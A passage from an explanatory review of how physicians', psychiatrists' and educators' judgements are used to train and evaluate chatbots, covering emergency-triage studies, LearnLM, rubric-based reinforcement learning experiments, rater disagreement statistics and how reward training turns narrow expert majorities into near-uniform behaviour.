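The direction of the effect varies. In an earlier experiment with a different asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in 0 of 25 attempts when it had to choose a letter and in all 25 when it could answer freely. The researchers first concluded that natural conversation restores the models' performance, but withdrew that general claim after the second experiment. They also acknowledge that the models may have given different advice in each format, so scoring may not explain the whole difference.

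The replication weakens the claim that chatbots miss half of emergencies, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT Health triages them reliably. The service had under-triaged only one of the four emergency variants that the researchers reused. This overstates its performance, because the reused variant of the vignette on asthma without findings was the only one of 16 for which it had recommended emergency care. The six other models also did badly on that vignette, choosing the emergency department in only 4 of 12 attempts with the original prompt. A physician who reviewed some of the answers doubted that the patient needed to go there, so part of the failure may be due to the answer key.

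Fraile Navarro and colleagues also improved the results without training. They instructed the models to reason like a frontline clinician and to consider separately how serious a condition is and how soon someone must see the patient. In a single run, GPT-5.3 Instant then scored 90.0% and GPT-5.4 scored 88.3%, the highest figures in their study.

Later results are more encouraging. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* evaluated 150 responses from each of three chatbots to patients' respiratory questions. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4 of 50 high-risk cases, compared with 8 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 for Grok 4.1. The study used different cases from the Mount Sinai test and included no older version of ChatGPT, so it can't show that OpenAI corrected the earlier fault. Ramaswamy and colleagues published their prompts, so researchers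 could repeat the January test on the service that OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) announced for American users in July. A better result would show that the advice had changed, but not that physicians or reinforcement learning were responsible.

### Training a model to teach

Success in teaching differs from success in medicine, because a tutor who gives an answer immediately may leave the student with nothing to work out, even though withholding one from a patient may put them at risk. *LearnLM* (2024) observes that AI systems present information by default instead of engaging a learner as a human tutor would, and describes a Google team's effort to correct this.

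The team trained the model to follow instructions about how to teach, rather than commit it to one definition of good tutoring. The team calls this pedagogical instruction following. The training examples included instructions describing the kind of teaching wanted in the replies that followed. For example, one instruction might ask for hints but no solutions for a 14-year-old learning algebra, and another might ask for a full explanation for an adult revising for an exam. Education specialists can therefore influence the model through its training data and, without further training, through the instructions that a teacher or software developer writes later.

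Google added this teaching data to Gemini's post-training mixture. As with Muse Spark, this does not show that the experts' judgements were used to reward the model.

Experts then compared LearnLM with other models across a range of learning scenarios, rating how strongly they favoured one model over the other. On average, they preferred LearnLM to GPT-4o by 31%, to Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 11%, and to Gemini 1.5 Pro by 13%. Although these models are now old, the comparison with Gemini 1.5 Pro is still informative because LearnLM was built from it. The two had far more in common than successive versions of ChatGPT, so the additional training is the most likely reason for the experts' preference. None of the health results comes from such a close comparison. However, the LearnLM comparison does not show whether ordinary raters or Google's own staff could have produced equally useful data.

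LearnLM's 13% lead over Gemini 1.5 Pro was slightly larger than its lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the training moved Gemini from roughly level with Claude to modestly ahead of it.

The LearnLM team designed its method so that Gemini could learn to teach alongside its other skills, which would reduce the need for a separate tutoring model. By May 2025, Google was testing its general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro as a tutor. In *Evaluating Gemini in an arena for learning* (2025), educators tried two models in turn without knowing which was which. A specialist in English wrote that Gemini had encouraged them to attempt the assignment themselves and had not pressured them. A specialist in second-language instruction complained that Claude 3.7 Sonnet simply gave the answers. Another English specialist realised how intimidating OpenAI's o3 had been only after trying Gemini, and might not have reported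 the problem if they had rated o3 alone.

These comments concern finished models from different companies, so they are weaker evidence of the teaching data's effect than the older comparison with Gemini 1.5 Pro. They are also only educators' opinions of the tutoring. Researchers would have to test what students could do afterwards without the tutor's help to find out whether the tutoring worked.

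## Do experiments show that the experts' input causes the change?

The direct test of experts' input is to train two copies of the same model with the same prompts and amount of computing, and vary only who writes the criteria for the reward. Physicians would write them for one copy, and lay people or a language model would write them for the other. Physicians who took no part in the training would then compare the two copies' answers without knowing which copy wrote which. The researchers would also repeat each training run, because runs with identical settings can produce somewhat different models.

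No published experiment seems to meet all of these conditions. A few come close, because they keep the model, prompts and training method the same and vary only who wrote the criteria. Their main weakness is that the judge is a model rather than a panel of independent physicians. They also use small open models, so their results may not carry over to the much larger models behind popular chatbots.

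### Rewards based on criteria do change a model

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 20,000 medical questions. GPT-4o wrote criteria for each question from a reference answer, and GPT-4o-mini used them to score the model's responses. For comparison, they trained another copy of the model with the same grader, which scored each response from 1 to 10 without any criteria. The copy trained with criteria scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench in relative terms. A parallel experiment in science produced a 7% relative gain on GPQA, a difficult multiple-choice test, so the benefit extended beyond tests that score responses against a checklist.

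Physicians wrote none of the criteria for those 20,000 questions. The reference answers came from existing datasets, and experts or stronger language models may have written them. The experiment is therefore good evidence that reinforcement learning with criteria changes behaviour, but it can't show how much the experts' input contributes.

In a smaller experiment on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations, the same team compared reinforcement learning with imitation. A model that imitated the experts' answers scored 20.4%, and one rewarded for meeting the physicians' criteria scored 34.8%. The test favours the second model, because HealthBench scores responses against the same kind of criteria that model was rewarded for meeting. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) found that the experts' own answers don't score highly on those criteria, so even a perfect imitator would have done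 poorly.

Lyu and colleagues avoided this problem by having GPT-5.1 write 9,000 answers designed to meet the physicians' criteria. When Qwen3-4B, another small model, was trained to imitate these answers, its score rose from 41.3% to about 52% on the 3,000 questions used in training, but showed no sustained improvement on 2,000 others. Their later models, trained by reinforcement learning on a different set of questions, did improve on HealthBench. This suggests that the training method matters, although the comparison is not exact because the questions differed.

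The formula that turns criteria into a reward can also matter a lot. Ahmadi and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on the heart-related questions in Gunjal's dataset, using half for imitation and half for reinforcement learning. They tried four formulas for combining the same kind of criteria into a reward, and the resulting models' accuracy on 500 heart-related HealthBench questions ranged from 0.396 to 0.502. The base model's accuracy was 0.362, and the improvement over it combines the effects of both training stages. Comparing experts' criteria with other people's is therefore fair only if both sets go through the same formula.

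### Experts' criteria against a model's

Gunjal's HealthBench experiment is the most direct comparison of criteria written by physicians with criteria written by a language model. Training with the physicians' criteria produced a score of 34.8% on 1,000 conversations held back from training. Criteria written by OpenAI's o3-mini produced 35.9% when it had access to reference answers and 32.0% when it did not. A grader with no criteria produced 23.9%.

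The gap between 34.8% and 35.9% is too small to show that o3-mini wrote better criteria than the physicians, and Gunjal and colleagues call the two results comparable. Their paper also reports 37.2% for what looks like nearly the same set-up with o3-mini's criteria, so scores may vary between similar runs by more than that gap. The points that physicians assigned to each criterion may also have had little influence, because the grader gave a single overall mark.

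Lyu and colleagues did find that physicians' input helped. They trained one copy of Qwen3-4B on the criteria GPT-5.1 drafted for their 7,034 questions, and another on the physicians' revisions of those criteria. The model scored 40.6 on HealthBench before training, 46.9 after training on the drafts, and 51.0 after training on the revised criteria, so the revisions account for about two fifths of the total gain. They account for only about a tenth on HealthBench Hard, where the score rose from 5.2 to 21.2 with the drafts and to 22.9 with the revised criteria.

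The results were also mixed on another medical test, LLMEval-Med. Physicians' revisions raised the score for reasoning from 39.2 to 46.1 but lowered the score for safety and ethics from 85.3 to 81.7. The lower safety score fits poorly with the paper's suggestion that physicians' supervision makes safety-critical behaviour more consistent.

Lyu's comparison may understate the physicians' contribution, because GPT-5.1's drafts already reflected their preferences. But it may also overstate the value of their expertise, because the revised criteria had benefited from being checked again. Another language model might have caught some of the same mistakes, but the experiment did not include a copy trained on drafts that a model had revised.

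Outside medicine, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, 2025) trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,864 problems in physics, chemistry, biology and mathematics. Experts had written an average of 18 criteria for each problem, and o3-mini wrote an alternative set. The table shows the three comparisons. Scores are comparable within a row but not between rows.

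| Study | Training prompts | Test | Model-written criteria | Expert criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gunjal and colleagues | About 3,500 HealthBench conversations | 1,000 other HealthBench conversations | 35.9 with reference answers, 32.0 without | 34.8 |
| Lyu and colleagues | 7,034 medical questions | HealthBench | 46.9, drafted from physicians' preferences | 51.0, revised by physicians |
| Rezaei and colleagues | 1,864 science and mathematics problems | 332 other problems with experts' criteria | 37.1 | 39.2 |

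The experts' criteria also gave Rezaei's model a higher win rate when Gemini 2.5 Pro judged its responses, 51.8% against 46.4%. The source of the criteria made little difference on tests with fixed answers. On GPQA, the model trained on o3-mini's criteria scored 36.6% and the one trained on the experts' criteria scored 36.2%.

Expertise may not explain even the 2.1-point advantage. Rezaei and colleagues ran the same experiment on everyday prompts, for which general annotators had written the criteria. Human-written criteria beat o3-mini's by 2.2 points (61.0 to 58.8), and the gap in win rate was larger than in science (62.2% against 52.8%). If specialist knowledge were the main reason for the advantage, the gap should be larger in science than on everyday prompts. A simpler explanation is that people in each project wrote the test criteria as well as the training criteria, so training on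 human-written criteria prepared a model more directly for the test.

A model could also improve the experts' criteria by adding to them. During training, o3-mini compared pairs of responses and wrote about eight new criteria per prompt, based on differences that the existing criteria had missed. Adding these to the experts' criteria raised the score on the science problems from 39.2 to as much as 41.5. That is slightly more than the gain from starting with the experts' criteria instead of o3-mini's.

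### When experts' criteria become general rules

Developers are unlikely to pay physicians to write criteria for every training prompt, so it matters whether a short list of general criteria would work as well. In *Health-SCORE*, Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026) grouped similar HealthBench criteria and condensed them into 29 reusable ones. One is that the model should not invent clinical information the user has not reported. For each prompt, a language model selects the relevant criteria, on average between 11 and 12.

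Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B on HealthBench conversations that involve health data, such as writing up a patient's notes. On conversations held back from training, the 8B model scored 0.345 with the reusable criteria, 0.321 with criteria that GPT-4.1 had written for each prompt, and 0.278 with a single instruction to follow the user's request. They describe the reusable criteria as competitive with the physicians' original ones, which they treat as an upper bound. The 8B model scored only 0.051 when it had to satisfy all 29 reusable criteria every time, so even sound clinical rules can ruin a reward if they are applied to the wrong conversations.

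Some of the advantage over GPT-4.1 may arise because the 29 reusable criteria were probably based on the test conversations as well as the training ones. The researchers checked 500 assignments of criteria to groups, which they say was 10% of the total. That implies about 5,000 criteria, roughly the number in all 477 conversations of this type. However, the reusable criteria also did best on a separate medical test, originally in Chinese, that was not used to write them.

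Some of the change may also come from prompting rather than reinforcement learning, because the researchers put the selected criteria in the model's prompt during training. Putting the criteria in GPT-5's prompt, without any training, raised its score for awareness of context from 0.23 to 0.50. A cleaner test would give both trained copies the same prompts, without the criteria, and vary only the reward.

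### Do model-written criteria make experts unnecessary?

The best case for doing without experts comes from combining several models. In *ConRub-Med*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to propose 20 to 30 criteria for each prompt. A fourth model removed faulty criteria and kept only those that all three models had proposed in some form. The researchers then trained copies of Qwen3-4B on 5,166 prompts, most of them medical, changing only the source of the criteria.

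On HealthBench Hard, the model scored 6.3 before training, between 23.6 and 26.0 after training on one model's criteria, and 32.7 after training on the criteria that all three models supported. Further changes raised the average to 39.0. These included deducting points for wrong statements, which the earlier scoring had treated like omissions, and comparing responses directly when every response to a prompt had earned the same reward.

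This is well above the 22.9 that Lyu and colleagues achieved with physicians' revisions and a very similar starting model. But the two teams used different questions and very different amounts of training. Lyu's runs typically stopped improving within 20 updates, whereas three passes through Zhu's prompts take more than 480 batches. Still, the results suggest that review by other models can improve criteria considerably, which makes it harder to attribute the gains from Lyu's revisions to medical expertise.

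Two medical experts also rated Zhu's criteria for 17 questions without knowing their source. They judged 99.3% of the criteria from the full process clinically relevant, compared with about 86% of those from a single model. Requiring the models to agree seems to remove irrelevant criteria, but Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that it can also remove a useful one that only one or two models thought of. If all three models overlook the same danger, no criterion will cover it, and a specialist is supposed to notice such omissions.

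Training on the agreed criteria also lowered the model's score on a test of following precise instructions from 87.3% to 45.3%, although the final version recovered to 74.7%. Zhu and colleagues used one training seed for these comparisons, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

Defenders of expert input can reply that model-written criteria often borrow from experts. Gunjal's results support this, since the score was almost 4 points lower when o3-mini wrote the criteria without seeing the reference answers. *RubricRAG* (2026) reports that models fail to reproduce the detailed, clinically grounded criteria that people write, and that showing a model examples from similar questions brings its criteria closest to the human-written ones. Even when no expert writes the criteria for a question, experts may have supplied the answer or examples the model used.

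But how much a model needs to borrow from physicians seems to depend on the model. Gunjal and colleagues also had several models write criteria without reference answers. Training with GPT-4o's criteria produced a score of 34.2%, compared with 34.8% for the physicians' criteria, though the two runs may have used slightly different numbers of training prompts. GPT-4o is now old, and newer models may need even less help. But because HealthBench is public, newer models may also have seen its criteria in training, in which case they would be borrowing from physicians even without reference answers.

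A further reply is that HealthBench consists of physicians' criteria, so a model's criteria count as good only when they lead to answers that physicians would reward. This is a strong reason to keep experts involved in testing, but a weaker reason to involve them in training. If anything, the test favours physicians' criteria, because the same group of physicians wrote the criteria for both the training and the test conversations. o3-mini's criteria did about as well despite this disadvantage, which is more impressive than a tie on a neutral test would be.

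Tkachenko and colleagues measured how far model-written criteria still differ from physicians' criteria by using both kinds to rank the same eight responses to each of 1,704 HealthBench questions. Their own method agreed best with the physicians, but its average rank correlation was only 0.388, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The correlation was somewhat higher in finance and law, at 0.516. The researchers did not measure how well two physicians' criteria would agree, so it is hard to know how much of the shortfall is due to the model.

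Even so, those imperfect criteria were useful for training. Tkachenko and colleagues used them to train Qwen3.5-9B on 1,204 HealthBench questions, and its score on physicians' criteria for 500 other questions rose by 20.5% in relative terms. Training on criteria from a rival automated method did slightly worse. The researchers had physicians' criteria for all 1,204 training questions but did not train a copy of the model on them. That comparison would have shown directly how much the remaining disagreement matters. They still recommend that experts review and improve the automated criteria.

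Another reason for caution about replacing experts is that, in most of these experiments, the model that wrote the criteria was much more capable than the one being trained. A small model can improve a great deal by learning to meet GPT-5.1's criteria, even if those criteria leave out things a physician would include. The developer of a leading model has no stronger model to write the criteria, so it may need specialists more. Zhu's results show that a trained model can sometimes match the three models that wrote its criteria, since Qwen3-4B scored 39.0 on HealthBench Hard after training and GPT-5 Mini, the best of those three on this test, scored 37.7. It is still unknown whether this would work for a model that already writes better answers than most physicians.

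### How much expert labelling is enough?

If experts' judgement does help, a developer may need less of it than the number of training prompts suggests. Lyu and colleagues trained a copy on criteria that GPT-5.1 had derived from their 119 principles. It scored 51.1 on HealthBench, almost exactly the same as the copy trained on the physicians' revised criteria. Adding the 16,872 questions that no physician had worked on raised the score to 52.9.

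They also varied the number of questions while keeping total training compute constant. Scores on HealthBench Hard rose steadily from 1,000 questions to 20,000, with the largest gains below 5,000. For a fixed amount of compute, applying experts' principles to many questions therefore seems better than training repeatedly on a few.

Another way to reduce human labelling is to ask people only about difficult cases. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o label every pair of responses in a preference dataset. They trained a reward model on those labels and looked for pairs where it scored the response GPT-4o had rejected higher, or scored the two almost equally. They automatically reversed the labels that the scores contradicted most strongly and sent a selection of the other doubtful pairs to people. They then trained a new reward model, giving the human labels extra weight,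 and repeated the process.

When humans labelled 6% of a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, the reward model predicted people's preferences with 89.6% accuracy, compared with GPT-4o's 74.7%. When they labelled 7% of a dataset of Reddit summaries, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 88.0%. The researchers then used the improved labels to train chat models through direct preference optimisation. On the first dataset, the resulting model beat a version trained only by imitation in 58.1% of comparisons. The win rate was 55.7% when humans labelled every pair, and 52.5% when they labelled the same small number of pairs chosen at random.

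These figures are weak evidence about specialists. Xu and colleagues recruited no annotators, and simulated human feedback with labels from two public datasets on subjects that need no professional knowledge. They also reversed 25% of the labels in one dataset and 20% in the other, because those labels conflicted with the predictions of a reward model trained on all the human labels. The "human" preferences therefore came partly from a reward model, which presumably makes them easier for another reward model to learn. Even 6% of 161,000 pairs is almost 10,000 labels, more than the number of questions that Lyu's physicians worked on.

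Applying the method to medicine would raise a further problem. It selects pairs for human labelling when a reward model trained on GPT-4o's labels is uncertain about them. Suppose GPT-4o consistently prefers a fluent reply that confuses two diseases with similar names. The reward model would learn the same preference and be confident about the pair, so the method would not send it to a physician. Targeted labelling saves money when the reward model is uncertain about most of the pairs it gets wrong, but specialists are most valuable for correcting the errors it makes confidently. A developer could reduce the risk by also sending physicians a random sample of the pairs on which the reward model is confident.

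### Changing only the rater

All the comparisons of experts' criteria above compare experts with language models, or one kind of criteria with another. To isolate the effect of expertise, researchers would need to train one model on specialists' judgements and another on lay people's judgements of the same responses. Jha's comparison of experts and crowdworkers had suitable labels, but no model was trained on them.

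Lyu and colleagues have the data to test this in medicine. The pairs of responses that their physicians labelled already had preference labels, which mostly reflect ordinary users' judgements. Physicians agreed with these original labels 60% to 64% of the time. The share of unanimous decisions implies that two physicians agreed with each other about 70% of the time. The difference is real but modest, and much of the disagreement between physicians and users would also occur between two physicians. Lyu's team reported no model trained on the users' labels. Training a reward model on each set of labels, and then a chat model with each reward model, would show whether the difference in labels changes the chat model's behaviour.

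Independent experts would still have to judge the results. Ahmadi and colleagues did part of this by asking a practising clinician to review 56 answers from their best heart model. The clinician found 61% of them acceptable but judged that 14% could cause serious or life-threatening harm if someone acted on them without further medical advice. The model scored lowest on awareness of context, averaging 2.64 out of 5. The clinician saw no answers from the untrained model, so the review does not show that training improved it.

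Adding that comparison need not be expensive. At the pace and pay of Lyu's physicians, reviewers could make 500 blind comparisons between the copy trained on GPT-5.1's drafts and the copy trained on physicians' revisions in about 45 hours for roughly $1,100.

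## What happens when the experts disagree?

A panel of experts can supply a reward only after someone combines their opinions into one. Lyu's team did this by majority vote, and its physicians often disagreed. The vote would have corrected an outvoted physician who had overlooked something, but it would also have overruled one who had a good reason to disagree, without anyone examining the disagreement.

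### Three psychiatrists and 360 responses

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, studied disagreement among mental health experts. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 invented messages from people with mild to severe symptoms. Three certified psychiatrists practised using the rating scales together for 90 minutes. Each then independently scored all 360 responses from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including correctness, empathy and potential harm. They did not know which model had written each response.

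The psychiatrists agreed poorly on every quality. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between responses rather than differences between raters. The ICC ranged from 0.087 for boundaries (how clearly a response explains the AI's limits and when to seek professional help) to 0.295 for active listening. Researchers commonly treat anything below 0.40 as poor. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised the reliability, but only to between 0.223 and 0.556.

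The experts disagreed most about some of the most dangerous situations. Their scores deviated by an average of 0.60 points for responses to suicidal thoughts and 0.57 for self-harm, compared with 0.46 for ADHD. They disagreed as much about responses to hallucinations as about responses to suicidal thoughts.

Jafari and colleagues interviewed the psychiatrists afterwards and traced the disagreement to three clinical outlooks. Expert A first asked whether a response could hurt someone, and generally accepted it if it could not. Expert B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and considered a safe but cold response a failure if it made the person close the chat. Expert C stressed that users differ in culture, isolation and access to care, none of which the model can detect. Their average scores were 4.19, 3.76 and 3.64, respectively.

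The experts disagreed most about boundaries. C gave a high score only if the response explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional, and so gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2. A was satisfied if a response suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 responses that A gave a 4, which is too consistent to be carelessness.

The study's main weakness is its panel of only three raters. Only one psychiatrist held each outlook, so the study can't separate the effect of an outlook from the effects of that person's strictness, specialty or experience. The psychiatrists also explained their ratings after giving them, so they may have found principles for choices they made by instinct. Nobody rated the same response twice, so we do not know how consistent each psychiatrist was. All three had trained in the United States. Jafari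 and colleagues present the result as proof that such disagreement can occur, and call for replication with other panels.

Part of their interpretation also conflicts with their rating scales. They argue that C saw the responses as more dangerous than the others did, because C gave the highest scores for severity and likelihood of harm (4.73 and 4.78). But a 5 on the published scales means no foreseeable harm, so by those scales C saw the responses as less dangerous than the others did. C could coherently think a response harmless but inadequate, though the paper describes a different outlook.

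The low ICC may also exaggerate the problem for reinforcement learning. A strict rater and a lenient one can give very different scores and still prefer the same response, so their preference labels would match. Under GRPO, a rater who deducted one point from everything would also not change the training. But the psychiatrists differed in more than strictness. B's scores for empathy and boundaries rose and fell together (a correlation of 0.90), while C's were almost unrelated (0.05). A study in which the psychiatrists chose between pairs of responses would show how much of the disagreement affects preferences.

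### How good is 74% agreement?

OpenAI's figures sound much better. When its clinicians judged whether responses were desirable or undesirable for the October 2025 update, they agreed 71% to 77% of the time, which the company calls "fair" reliability.

The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. OpenAI's clinicians made a yes-or-no judgement, so two of them could agree that a response was desirable even if one thought it excellent and the other acceptable. On Jafari's five-point scales, that would count as a disagreement. The two groups also rated different responses. Most importantly, OpenAI's figure is raw agreement, which includes agreement that would occur by chance.

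Cohen's kappa corrects for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two clinicians agree on 74% of responses, the middle of OpenAI's range. If each approves half the responses, they would agree on 50% by chance (25% both approve plus 25% both reject), so kappa is 0.24 divided by 0.50, or 0.48. If each approves 80%, they would agree on 68% by chance (64% plus 4%), and kappa falls to 0.06 divided by 0.32, or about 0.19.

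| Responses each clinician approves | Chance agreement | Kappa at 74% agreement | Share of one clinician's rejections that the other approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.48 | 26% |
| 80% | 68% | 0.19 | 65% |

The last column shows why this matters for training. When each clinician approves 80% of the responses, they mostly agree about good ones. If one rejects a response, the other approves it about two times in three, so their labels are a poor guide to what the model should stop doing. OpenAI doesn't say what share of responses its clinicians approved, so outsiders can't calculate the kappa.

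In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians about whether a response met a particular criterion. The physicians agreed in 77.5% of cases, but because they marked the criterion as met 77% of the time, they would have agreed in about 65% of cases by chance. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is therefore roughly 0.36 when all the criteria are pooled.

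Kappa can also understate how well raters agree. If almost every response is good, raters would agree on most of them by chance, so a few disagreements lower kappa sharply. The ICC has a similar weakness. Developers would do best to publish the individual ratings, so that others can see which responses the raters disagreed on.

### Would better instructions help?

Jafari and colleagues argue that clearer instructions would not have resolved the psychiatrists' differences, because each was applying a legitimate clinical philosophy. But some of the disagreement seems to come from their scale for boundaries, which combines two questions. A 2 is for a response that has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment, and a 4 is for one that clearly states its role and recommends professional care where needed. A response that recommends a doctor but never mentions being an AI meets half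 of each description. Psychiatrist C focused on the missing disclaimer, and A on the recommendation. Scoring the two separately would probably have removed much of the disagreement.

*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) used more specific questions and found much better agreement. Clinicians filled in a 30-item form about 90 simulated conversations, most of which involved some risk of suicide, with three clinicians rating each one. The items covered specific behaviour, such as whether the chatbot had asked directly about suicidal thoughts. The clinicians' Krippendorff's alpha, a measure like kappa that works for more than two raters, was 0.77, compared with an overall alpha of 0.15 for the three psychiatrists in Jafari's study.

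The form may not be the only reason the clinicians agreed so often. All six worked for Spring Health, a mental health company that also employed most of the researchers, and they received feedback after each batch of 30 conversations. Working and training together may have given them a shared outlook. The chatbots' behaviour also ranged from best practice to potentially harmful, and such wide variation makes high reliability easier to achieve. Even so, the three clinicians were not unanimous in about a quarter of the ratings. When two clinicians disagreed, the most common split was between best practice and a high potential for harm.

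Experts also disagree because they lack information. Expert B told Jafari's team that rating a response meant imagining who would receive it, and that another rater might imagine someone else. In Borgohain and Mariathas's larger study, physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.2% when it contained no notable uncertainty. The rate was almost as low, 13.4%, when the only uncertainty was in the medicine itself. Physicians seem able to agree on how to answer an unsettled medical question, perhaps because they can agree that the response should acknowledge the uncertainty.

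This supports the view that many disagreements are avoidable, but missing context accounted for only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and most of the rest is unexplained. Some of it may arise because individual physicians are inconsistent. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who saw the same borderline breast biopsy twice repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. HealthBench's physicians never judged a case twice, so the data don't measure how consistent each physician was.

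Raters would agree more if every training prompt gave the patient's age, history and access to care. But real users often leave these details out, and a model trained only on complete descriptions would get little practice in deciding when to ask for them.

The individual rater also mattered less in the HealthBench data than in Jafari's. The physician's identity explained only 2.4% of the variation in HealthBench judgements, whereas A and C disagreed consistently. This is probably because the HealthBench physicians judged whether a response met a stated criterion, and whoever wrote the criterion had already decided what a good response should contain. If C had written the criteria, one would have required a reminder that the user was talking to an AI. A would have agreed that most responses failed that criterion, while still thinking that the reminder didn't matter.

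Better instructions can make labels more consistent by clearing up confusion, which is a real improvement, or by deciding a disputed question before the raters see it. Asking the experts separately whether a response contains a reminder and whether it needs one would distinguish between the two. If they agree on the first question but not the second, more training in the rating scale won't make them agree unless it persuades someone to give up a clinical view. On present evidence, ambiguous wording and missing context seem to cause a good part of the disagreement, but it is hard to explain that way why some trained clinicians rate a response as best practice and others rate the same response as harmful.

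### How a two-to-one vote becomes near-certainty

Suppose three psychiatrists compare two responses to a user in distress. Response A gives the user a crisis line number and ends the conversation, while response B gives the same number but keeps talking. Two prefer A and one prefers B. The Bradley-Terry formula fits these votes exactly when A's reward is higher than B's by ln 2, or about 0.69.

So far, the reward model has recorded the split accurately. Reinforcement learning then looks for the behaviour that earns the highest reward, minus a penalty for departing from the starting model. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use a known formula for the best solution. For two responses, it gives:

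final odds of A = starting odds of A × e^(reward gap / penalty weight)

If the model starts out equally likely to give A or B and the penalty weight is 0.1, the best solution favours A by e^(0.69/0.1) to 1. Since 0.69 is approximately the natural log of 2, that ratio is 2^10, or 1,024, to 1. The psychiatrist who preferred B had a third of the votes, but users would see B in about one in a thousand conversations.

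The result depends heavily on the penalty, and also on the starting model. With a penalty weight of 1 and a starting model that gives A and B equally often, the final odds are 2 to 1, the same as the vote. With no penalty, a majority of 51% to 49% would make the model choose A every time. If the starting model gave B nine times as often as A, a penalty weight of 1 would leave B ahead by 4.5 to 1 despite the vote, while a weight of 0.1 would still put A ahead by about 114 to 1.

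These are the end points of ideal training, and developers often stop earlier. A reward model also learns from thousands of comparisons, so it may not reproduce any one vote exactly. But GRPO can also exaggerate a narrow majority. If half of the sampled responses resemble A and half resemble B, its formula gives A an advantage of +1 and B an advantage of −1, however small the gap between their rewards.

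Three votes are also weak evidence of what psychiatrists in general think. If the profession were evenly divided, a panel of three would always produce a majority, and in three cases out of four the vote would be two to one. The model could therefore learn to respond one way almost every time because of who happened to be on the panel.

Tests on real labels suggest that reward models do hide disagreement among raters. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, found that raters had diverging preferences in 39% of the comparisons in one public dataset and 24% in another. Standard reward models favoured one response about as strongly in these cases as when raters agreed. Using the gap between the two responses' reward scores to identify the comparisons that had divided raters worked slightly worse than guessing. Most of the prompts were everyday requests, and the raters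 often differed over length or format, so the proportions may not apply to psychiatry.

Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the usual penalty with a term that rewards variety, so that the model's choices match the proportions in the reward model. In their experiments, this reduced the mismatch by 29% for one small model and 41% for another. The unmodified method badly damaged one model's writing, so they applied it only to responses that were reasonably likely under the starting model.

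Matching the vote makes sense for recommending films, but it is an odd way to treat patients. One user in three would get, at random, the response that most of the panel had rejected. A hospital whose psychiatrists disagreed about suicidal patients would normally choose one policy or look for features of the patient that made one approach better. Near-uniform behaviour may therefore be right when a decision is necessary. The problem is that the standard method turns a narrow majority into a firm policy without anyone deciding that it should.

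### Ways to combine the experts' judgements

Developers can handle disagreement at several stages, from choosing the raters to writing the final answer. Each method loses something.

| Method | What it preserves | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | The most common verdict | The size of the majority and the minority's reasons |
| Adjudication | A verdict the panel has discussed, with reasons | Dissent that gives way during discussion |
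| Consensus criteria only | Requirements with wide support | Guidance on disputed questions |
| Weighting by competence | The verdicts of raters with good records | Correct judgements by raters with low weights |
| Asking the right specialist | Knowledge of the particular subject | The views of other specialties |
| Modelling the distribution | How much raters differ | Usually, who held each view and why |
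| Stating the disagreement | The main options, for the user to consider | A single clear recommendation |

Averaging scores can produce a verdict that no expert held, which a majority vote at least avoids. If psychiatrist A gives a response 4 for boundaries and psychiatrist C gives it 2, the average is 3. On Jafari's scale, a 3 describes a partial disclaimer and slightly too much direction, which is not what either psychiatrist said.

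Combining experts' votes can also favour a response that most of them like less than another. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that standard preference learning implicitly follows the Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point each time a voter ranks it above another option. Suppose three of five psychiatrists rank three responses A, B, C and the other two rank them B, C, A. A gets six points and B gets seven, so B earns the higher reward, although three of the five prefer A to B. Those three could have made A win by falsely ranking B last, so the rule gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences.

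Adjudication works best when discussion can reveal a fact that someone missed. *PhysicianBench* (2026), a test of AI systems on hospital records, had a panel of 11 physicians check its 100 tasks. The physicians approved or rejected each proposed edit, gave a reason, and repeated the process until a task had full approval. The same procedure could catch a wrong dose in a training example. Jafari and colleagues doubt that it would help with responses to people in distress, because the experts might agree under social pressure rather than because they had found the answer. Expert B said, "There's no blood test for a good response." A developer could reduce this risk by recording votes before and after the discussion, and the reasons for any remaining disagreement.

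A more cautious approach is to train only on criteria that most experts accept. Karan Singhal told The Cognitive Revolution that HealthBench Consensus includes a criterion for a conversation only if several physicians reviewed it and most agreed that it applied. This keeps one physician's peculiar preference from shaping the model, but physicians can accept a criterion and still disagree about whether a response meets it. Borgohain and Mariathas found the 22.5% disagreement rate on these consensus criteria. Recent OpenAI models already meet nearly all of the criteria, so they leave little for a model to learn. On the disputed questions, the experts would provide no reward, and the model's behaviour would depend on its earlier training and other signals, such as what users like.

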